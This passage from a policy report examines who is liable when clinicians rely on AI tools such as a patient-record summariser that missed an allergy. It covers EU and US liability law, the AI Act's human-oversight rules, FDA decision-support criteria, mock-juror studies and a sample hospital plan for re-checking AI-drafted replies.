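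The family can claim against one party, and that party need not be the doctor. Under joint liability, an injured person can claim the full sum from any one of the responsible parties, who then divide it among themselves. In England, someone harmed in a National Health Service hospital normally claims against the hospital trust rather than the individual doctor. A hospital that has paid can then claim against the AI provider, and it has far better access to the contract and the test results than a family does.

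*Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* recommends layered accountability. It argues that shielding clinicians who reasonably rely on a certified system would encourage automation bias, while treating AI as a mere tool, the opposite extreme, lets developers and hospitals pass on risks from systems they control. Layered accountability is the better policy, given the evidence about how doctors review AI outputs.

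### The law in Europe

*Governance of artificial intelligence for health systems, WHO European Region* (Adib, Letchford and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey by WHO's European regional office that 50 of the region's 53 member states answered between June 2024 and March 2025. Only four of the 50 (8%) had liability standards for AI in health, which determine who is responsible when a system makes an error or causes harm, and 86% called legal uncertainty the main barrier to using AI. Countries without such standards still have ordinary negligence and product law, but patients and doctors there have to guess how a court will apply those laws to AI.

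The EU has since changed half of that law through its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, which expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. A version of the summary tool released earlier would normally fall under the 1985 directive, and lawyers long disputed whether that directive covered software.

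Under the new directive, a manufacturer must compensate people for injuries from a defective product without proof that it was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The man could ask the court to order the provider to disclose evidence. If technical complexity made his case excessively difficult to prove, the court could presume a defect or a causal link once he had shown that it was likely. The doctor's mistake would not reduce what the provider owed him.

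The directive covers manufacturers and certain others in the supply chain, such as importers. It does not cover the man's treatment by the doctor or the hospital, unless the hospital built the tool or substantially modified it. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered fault-based claims against hospitals and doctors, and it contained the presumption of causality that WHO describes. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw this proposal, the example on which WHO based its first option, because it saw no prospect of agreement. National law still governs most of what the man could claim from the hospital.

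Duffourc and Gerke (2023) argued in *The proposed EU Directives for AI liability leave worrying gaps* that, even with both directives, patients injured by a "black-box" system, whose reasoning nobody can follow, could lose claims against both manufacturers and health-care providers. The allergy case could end this way. A court might find that a tool whose manufacturer discloses that it misses one allergy in 200 is as safe as people are entitled to expect, and that a busy doctor acted reasonably in relying on it. Nobody would then have to compensate the injured man.

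WHO returned to these problems in a policy brief of 10 November 2026. According to the summary in TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's *Artificial intelligence and liability in health systems across the WHO European region* (2026), existing rules may not deal adequately with AI that contributes to clinical decisions. Complexity makes it hard for patients to prove fault and causation, and uncertainty over whether manufacturers, professionals or organisations are responsible may leave gaps in accountability. WHO proposes measures to strengthen accountability, clarify responsibilities and improve access to redress.

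A government could make responsibilities clearer without improving redress. A law that made the provider responsible for omissions would help the provider buy the right insurance, but the man would gain little if he could not obtain the logs of what the tool did.

### Malpractice law in the United States

In the United States, jurors commonly decide whether a doctor was negligent after hearing each side's medical experts describe good practice. Many states judge the doctor by what other physicians customarily do, and some have switched to what a reasonable physician would do.

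Giving penicillin to a patient with a documented allergy looks like a clear breach of duty. If the doctor relied on an AI summary that omitted the allergy, her best defence would be that careful doctors now rely on such summaries, and that defence would grow stronger as more of them did. If use became widespread, a doctor who refused to use the tool, and missed the allergy while reading the record herself, might eventually have to explain why she had refused.

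The hospital may be liable for its employees' negligence or for its own poor choice of tool. Claims against software companies are less predictable, partly because US courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. Manufacturers of drugs and many devices can often satisfy their duty to warn by warning the physician instead of the patient. If courts extended that rule to AI, a notice on the doctor's screen could protect the software company and weaken the doctor's legal position.

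The US Supreme Court has partly settled whether a regulator's approval ends liability, though in cases about older devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that federal law blocks most state damages claims over the safety of a device that has passed the Food and Drug Administration's strictest review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed claims over a device that reached the market by an easier route, which required showing that it resembled an existing device. Most medical AI has taken the easier route, so its makers cannot count on approval as a defence.

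No court has yet issued a leading judgment on who pays when a clinician relies on a language model. BMJ Future Health (2026) reports that current US lawsuits may bring clarity, and quotes Henrietta Hughes, England's patient safety commissioner, who sees "no clear consensus at present". Judgments may accumulate slowly because most malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them. Lawyers consider what a jury would probably have done when they negotiate those settlements, so jurors' attitudes are worth studying.

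### How mock jurors judge a doctor who follows AI

Legal scholars had warned that malpractice law favours standard care and would therefore discourage doctors from taking unusual advice from AI. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this on a representative sample of 2,000 US adults in March 2020. Each participant read about a doctor treating ovarian cancer at a hospital that routinely used an approved AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient came to harm in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

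Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added German participants. Physicians' opinions matter more in German courts, where those of court-appointed medical experts are often decisive. The table gives the average ratings. A higher rating means that participants thought the decision was more reasonable, so the risk of liability is lower.

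| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard care, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard care, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard care, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints the German physicians' rating for accepting nonstandard advice as 60.07, evidently a slip for 6.07.)

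All four groups judged a doctor more harshly for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. When the advice was nonstandard, rejecting it did not clearly protect her. In the 2020 figures, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended that dose and 4.55 if it had not, although her patient received the same treatment.

Hindsight may partly explain this effect. Participants knew that the patient had been harmed, so when the doctor had rejected the AI's advice, they could easily conclude that the AI had been right. Real jurors would also know about the harm, so the effect is a problem for doctors whether or not it is fair.

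Tobia and colleagues predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would strengthen as AI became more common. Surveys of US adults have not shown this so far. The penalty for rejecting standard advice was 1.90 points in 2020 and 0.71 in 2023. The two surveys recruited participants separately, so attitudes may not have changed that much, but the later result gives doctors a weaker reason to defer to AI advice.

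The ratings also differ from a court's verdict. Nearly all the averages lie above the midpoint of the scale, which suggests that many participants found even the less popular decisions defensible. Participants read one short scenario and heard no expert witnesses. The German physicians numbered only 248 and came from four academic hospitals.

Still, the incentive could undermine clinician oversight. Suppose, using invented figures, that a doctor doubts the AI's standard advice and expects harm in 2% of such cases if she follows it and in 1% if she overrides it. If juries would find against her in 30% of the harmful cases after she followed the AI and in 60% after she overrode it, her legal risk is 0.6% either way. Overriding the AI would halve the number of patients harmed without reducing her legal risk. If juries found against her slightly more often after an override, overriding would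 increase that risk.

Experiments in radiology are closer to the allergy case because they concern something a doctor missed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes mock jurors who judged a radiologist for overlooking a brain bleed. His defence was weaker if the AI had found the bleed. If the AI had missed it too, half the jurors sided with the patient, but only a third did when they also learned how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong.

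Publishing the summary tool's omission rate might therefore help the doctor's defence, but it could harm the hospital's, since a hospital that knew the rate would have to explain what it had done about it. This gives hospitals a reason not to measure their tools' omission rates, unless the law also penalises them for failing to measure.

Blame also seems to depend on what the clinician does before consulting the AI. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people judged another hypothetical missed bleed. They were less inclined to blame a radiologist who had read the scan alone and then again with the AI's result than one who had read it only with AI. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that the study did not examine why. Participants may have seen the first reading as proof that the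 radiologist had done his own work.

This incentive is better than an incentive to agree with the AI, provided the first reading is genuine. The doctor in the allergy case could not have read the whole record first, but she could have asked the daughter about allergies and written down the answer before opening the summary.

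## How laws and hospitals put oversight into practice

Laws on human oversight place most of their duties on the companies that supply AI and the organisations that use it, because individual doctors cannot do everything that oversight requires. Doctors need no law to check an AI summary by asking a patient's family about allergies, but they cannot test the summary tool themselves, add time to their schedules for checking or switch the software off for the whole hospital.

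### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the most detailed attempt so far to make human oversight a legal duty. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. These include most AI that helps diagnose or treat patients, because such software usually counts as a medical device that an outside body must certify.

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the Commission's online text of the law, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people who oversee it must be able to do five things, which the summary tool that left out the penicillin allergy can illustrate:

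- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults. The provider would have to tell the hospital that the tool may miss allergies recorded only in old letters.
- Stay aware of automation bias. The provider might show a reminder beside each summary, or supply training material.
- Interpret the output correctly. A doctor must be able to tell whether an empty allergy line means that the patient has no allergies or only that the software found none.
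- Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output. The doctor can open the record instead, though nobody can reverse a dose of penicillin.
- Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state. The hospital can safely switch off the summary tool because the records are still there. An insulin pump may need to fall back on a fixed dose.

A provider can build these oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where it is used.

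Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee an AI system. It does not oblige a doctor to review every summary, so a hospital could comply by supervising some systems without checking each output. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for a cancer diagnosis. This flexibility is sensible because hospitals could not afford a second reader for every AI output, but it means a hospital could comply without finding out how many errors its doctors miss.

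The clause on automation bias is the hardest to enforce because it is difficult to prove that a doctor with forty messages waiting stayed aware of the risk, even if the provider can prove that it displayed a warning. In the trial in Pakistan, bad advice lowered even trained doctors' scores. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias.

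Article 26 fills part of this gap by giving duties to the deployer, in this case the hospital. The compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* explains that the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also give them the necessary support. The doctor in the allergy case had the competence and authority, but not the time to read 400 pages. A regulator could reasonably treat time as part of the necessary support, although the Act does not mention it. The hospital must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, gives more detail on Article 14 in its *Human oversight guideline*.

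### When the European duties begin

None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The start date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices, and from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists separately as high-risk, including software that triages emergency patients. The EU said it postponed the duties because technical standards and national certification arrangements were late.

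A system on the market before the date the rules start to apply to it will be covered only if its design later changes significantly. A hospital could therefore buy a summary tool in July 2028 and use it for years without Article 14 applying. The exemption may not last long for LMM products, because companies replace the underlying model so often. However, the law does not specify whether a new model counts as a significant change. Systems intended for use by public authorities, which probably include many tools in public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

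The Omnibus also weakened a duty on training. The original Act required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy". They now only have to take measures to support its development, which is easier for a small clinic but gives it less reason to check what its staff have learned.

Device makers had hoped for a bigger change. Their trade association, MedTech Europe, reports that the European Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements into device law, but that the Council, which represents the member states, kept both sets of rules. *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*, from Team-NB, the association of bodies that certify devices, confirms that the AI Act's requirements still apply directly to medical AI.

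The argument continues in a separate revision of device law. In December 2026, the Parliament's health committee supported removing requirements that appear in both laws, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. The full Parliament aims to vote in early 2027, according to a progress report by the Council of the EU (2026). Removing duplicates should not harm oversight if Article 14 is kept, since current device law has nothing as detailed.

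### The American test: can a clinician check the basis?

In the United States, clinician oversight helps to decide whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a product at all. Congress exempted some decision-support software from device regulation in 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the exemption. The software must meet four criteria:

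1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, and does not replace or direct her judgement.
4. It enables her to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

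For the fourth criterion, FDA (2026) recommends that the supplier describe in plain language what information the software uses, how it was developed and how well it performed in clinical studies. The output should also show what is missing or uncertain for the particular patient. In one of the FDA's examples, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its supplier trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites but does not adequately disclose the inputs or which variables influenced a recommendation. The software is a device because the doctor cannot review the basis for its recommendations. Software in another example is exempt because it lists treatments for kidney failure, identifies the guidelines it follows and shows how the patient matches their criteria.

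The FDA also considers that software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to check it. It therefore treats a sepsis alarm as a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has still not explained when a decision is "time critical".

The FDA considers whether a doctor could check the software's output. This is a better test than whether a doctor will be present, because suppliers must show their evidence. But the FDA judges the software's intended use and design, not the clinic's workload, so a product can pass because a doctor could check its output in ten minutes, even if her clinic gives her only one minute to do so.

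The 2026 guidance also relaxed the third criterion. Software that gives a single recommendation normally fails it, but the FDA now does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Radiologists did worst with GPT-4's list of five diagnoses, so a single recommendation is not obviously more dangerous than a list. However, it will usually be the supplier who decides, before the doctor sees the case, that only one option is appropriate.

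### How LMMs fare under the FDA's rules

The FDA has not published a separate test for LMMs, but the four criteria can be used to classify many of their uses. An LMM product that interprets an X-ray fails the first criterion. One that advises patients fails the third, although the FDA does not enforce its device rules against every low-risk product. A text-only tool for clinicians could be exempt if it is limited to a defined task and shows its sources.

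The fourth criterion will be hard to meet for an LMM that answers any medical question, because its supplier cannot describe how well it performs for every kind of patient and question. The reasoning it displays may also differ from how it reached the answer, so a doctor who reads that reasoning has not necessarily reviewed the basis for the answer. Citations help only if the doctor reads them and judges them correctly.

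The summary tool in the allergy case is harder to classify. The FDA lists patient summaries among the functions that can be exempt, but it also expects recommendations to be based on inputs that include all material information. A supplier could argue that a summary is not a recommendation. A general chatbot is even harder to regulate as a device, because that classification depends on the maker's intended use, and the maker may claim no medical purpose.

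MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported after August 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Doctors were using a lot of generative AI by then, so it was reaching them as exempt software, administrative software or general chatbots.

The FDA has begun to consider rules for generative AI products that are regulated as medical devices. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with comments due by 19 October. The agency stresses that the paper is not even draft guidance. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists what makes these products difficult to regulate: they accept open-ended inputs, give variable outputs, perform several subtasks, and can change when the supplier alters the model,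 the prompts or the guardrails.

According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper proposes rating each function by its autonomy and by the harm a wrong output could do. A health risk score would rate low for autonomy, and prescribing a drug would rate high. Functions for patients might need stricter controls, because patients are less able to recognise an error. Rating functions this way would fit the evidence better than a single rule for all AI outputs.

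The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). That could be reasonable for a product whose behaviour changes anyway, but it would make patients' safety depend on hospitals finding errors that their doctors had missed.

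### When an insurer refuses to pay

Some US states directly limit how health insurers use AI. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Insurers may still use AI to sort requests, but the AI must use the patient's own history and circumstances, not just data about groups. Texas and Arizona have since passed their own limits on automated denials.

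California's law lets insurers use software to approve requests, so clinicians only have to review decisions that could deprive a patient of care. The same rule would be dangerous for prescriptions, because approving one can harm the patient.

A licensed reviewer can still approve a denial without thinking about it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, a large US insurer, had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months with the help of a matching program, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. If the figure is right, the doctors signed the denials without really reviewing them, and a law requiring only a reviewer's signature would not have helped the patients. State insurance laws also generally do not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves, and these employers cover most Americans who have insurance through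 work.

In June 2026, the American Medical Association adopted policies that address some of these weaknesses. It opposes replacing physician review of coverage decisions with autonomous or semi-autonomous AI, and wants the reviewers to have relevant expertise, according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026). Insurers would have to disclose the clinical logic, data and guidelines behind a refusal. The association also wants audits every year and whenever the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines change significantly. For AI that advises doctors, it plans to work on standards for validation, explanation and citing evidence.

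These policies commit the association to lobbying but do not bind insurers. The association supports them with a survey in which 61% of physicians were concerned that AI was leading to more denials. The survey measured concern, and only the insurers' own records could show whether the physicians are right. Audits with published results would answer that question much better than another survey.

### WHO's proposals and existing law

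WHO has proposed five instruments that governments could use to oversee LMMs. Existing laws come close to some of them, mostly through general rules for medical devices.

| WHO's proposal | Closest existing rule | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator assesses and approves LMMs for health care | The US, the EU and many other countries require authorisation or certification of medical-device software | General chatbots with no stated medical purpose |
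| Impact assessments, audited by third parties | The AI Act will make some deployers assess the effects of certain high-risk systems on fundamental rights | An outside audit, and systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices |
| Independent audits after release | EU device makers must monitor their products, and certification bodies inspect the makers | Published results for different groups of patients |
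| Limits on experimental use outside trials | EU and US rules govern clinical studies of unapproved devices | A doctor who tries out a public chatbot on a patient's case |
| Human oversight colleges of professionals and patients | France has debated and promoted a similar idea | A legal requirement, which no country appears to have |

Regulators now seem most interested in the third proposal. In September 2025, the FDA asked for advice on measuring how AI devices perform in real use, including how to detect changes in performance and involve human overseers, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). The agency said it was requesting comment, not setting new expectations. The audits WHO wants would go further because someone other than the maker would carry them out.

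Human oversight colleges resemble a French proposal for a "human guarantee", under which professionals and patients regularly review how an AI system is working. David Gruson, who has promoted the idea, was an observer on WHO's expert group. France's 2021 bioethics law includes some of the same ideas. Doctors who use a machine-learning device must make sure the patient knows about it and must have access to the data and results, while designers must make the system explainable to its users. The law does not require a college, but a hospital could still set one up. It would be most useful if its members reviewed actual errors rather than the supplier's presentations.

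### An oversight plan for one tool

Suppose a hospital uses an LMM to draft replies to patients' messages, including the dizzy patient's. In the first month, doctors send 2,000 replies without changing the draft's medical content. A plan for the tool might look like this, with invented figures.

| Question | The hospital's rule |
|---|---|
| Who reviews what? | Clerks check drafts about appointments. Doctors check drafts about symptoms or treatment. Messages about chest pain or suicidal thoughts get no draft and go straight to a nurse. |
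| How long does a review take? | Two minutes for each clinical draft. A doctor with 20 drafts a day has 40 minutes in her schedule for them. |
| What does the hospital log? | The draft, the reply sent and the time between them. A doctor who overrides medical content also picks a reason, such as "wrong fact" or "something missing". |
| How many accepted drafts does it re-check? | 400 of the 2,000, chosen at random. A second doctor or a pharmacist compares each reply with the full record. |
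| What suspends the tool? | Five serious errors among the 400, or a single error that seriously injures a patient. |

One risk of the first rule is that software may do the sorting and could file a patient's message such as "Can I come in sooner? I'm getting breathless" under appointments. A nurse should therefore also read a sample of the messages filed there.

A doctor who typically sends a reply 15 seconds after opening the draft is probably not checking it against the record, though the times alone don't prove this. The hospital should first ask whether she has the 40 minutes, because telling her to be more careful will not help if her clinic has filled them with patients.

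Overrides reveal only the errors that doctors notice. The re-checks are there to find the rest, so they have to cover replies that doctors accepted. If a share p of those replies contains a serious error, the chance that n re-checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the serious error rate is 2%, 50 re-checks have only a 64% chance of finding an error. The hospital needs 149 for a 95% chance. But finding one error does not show that the rate is as high as 2%. A tool with a rate of 0.5%, which the hospital might accept, would also produce at least one error in 149 re-checks about half the time. If the hospital suspended a tool after a single error, it would often suspend one with an acceptable error rate.

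The plan therefore uses 400 re-checks and suspends a tool if they find five serious errors. A tool with a serious error rate of 2% would reach that limit about 90% of the time, while a tool with a rate of 0.5% would reach it only about 5% of the time. These figures assume that the second checker finds every serious error. If she finds 80% of them, the chance of suspending the tool with the 2% rate falls to about 77%, so she should have more time than the first doctor and should not know who approved the reply.

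At five minutes each, the 400 re-checks take about 33 hours. That is a lot of time, but at a 2% error rate, 40 patients a month would receive a seriously wrong reply. After a good first month, the hospital might cut the re-checks to 100 a month. It would then need about six weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing even one error at that rate, so it should return to 400 whenever the supplier changes the model.

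Someone must also be able to suspend the tool at any time without asking the supplier. The plan should name that person, as well as whoever will write the replies by hand and contact the patients who received wrong ones. Each month, a committee of doctors, nurses, pharmacists and patients could review the errors and decide whether to keep the tool. Participants in a WHO/Europe forum thought that governing AI sometimes requires a willingness to delay or reject a tool, according to UNRIC's *Progress on AI in health should be determined by strength of governance*. A hospital will find that easier if it agrees on the limit before anyone depends on the software.

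### How far practice lags behind

Hospitals in many European countries would have to write such a plan with little national help. In a July speech, *Govern AI in health before the gaps become irreversible*, WHO's regional director for Europe said that 8% of countries in the region had an AI strategy specifically for health, while nearly two-thirds already used AI in diagnostics (Kluge, 2026). Almost 40% had no ethical guidance on AI in health, and fewer than half had assessed whether their laws were fit for purpose.

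WHO/Europe's release *Is your doctor's AI safe?* (2025) gave the same figures eight months earlier, from the survey that also covered liability standards. Of the 50 countries that answered, 32 (64%) used AI-assisted diagnostics, four (8%) had a health AI strategy and seven more (14%) were developing one. The answers were more than a year old when Kluge spoke, so some of those seven may have finished their strategies since.

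At least 28 countries were therefore using AI diagnostics without a strategy of this kind. A general AI strategy, device law or data protection law may still cover hospitals in those countries. The figure on ethical guidance is also hard to interpret, because WHO's totals do not show how many of the countries without guidance reported using AI diagnostics. Eighteen of the 50 countries did not report using them, and these could account for nearly all of those without guidance.

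The training figures are more worrying for clinician oversight. Kluge said that only one country in five teaches health professionals about AI before they qualify, and one in four offers training after. Individual hospitals and suppliers may offer more training than their governments do. But from August 2028, hospitals in the EU will have to assign trained people to oversee new high-risk medical devices, and the doctors who qualify that summer are already studying for their degrees.
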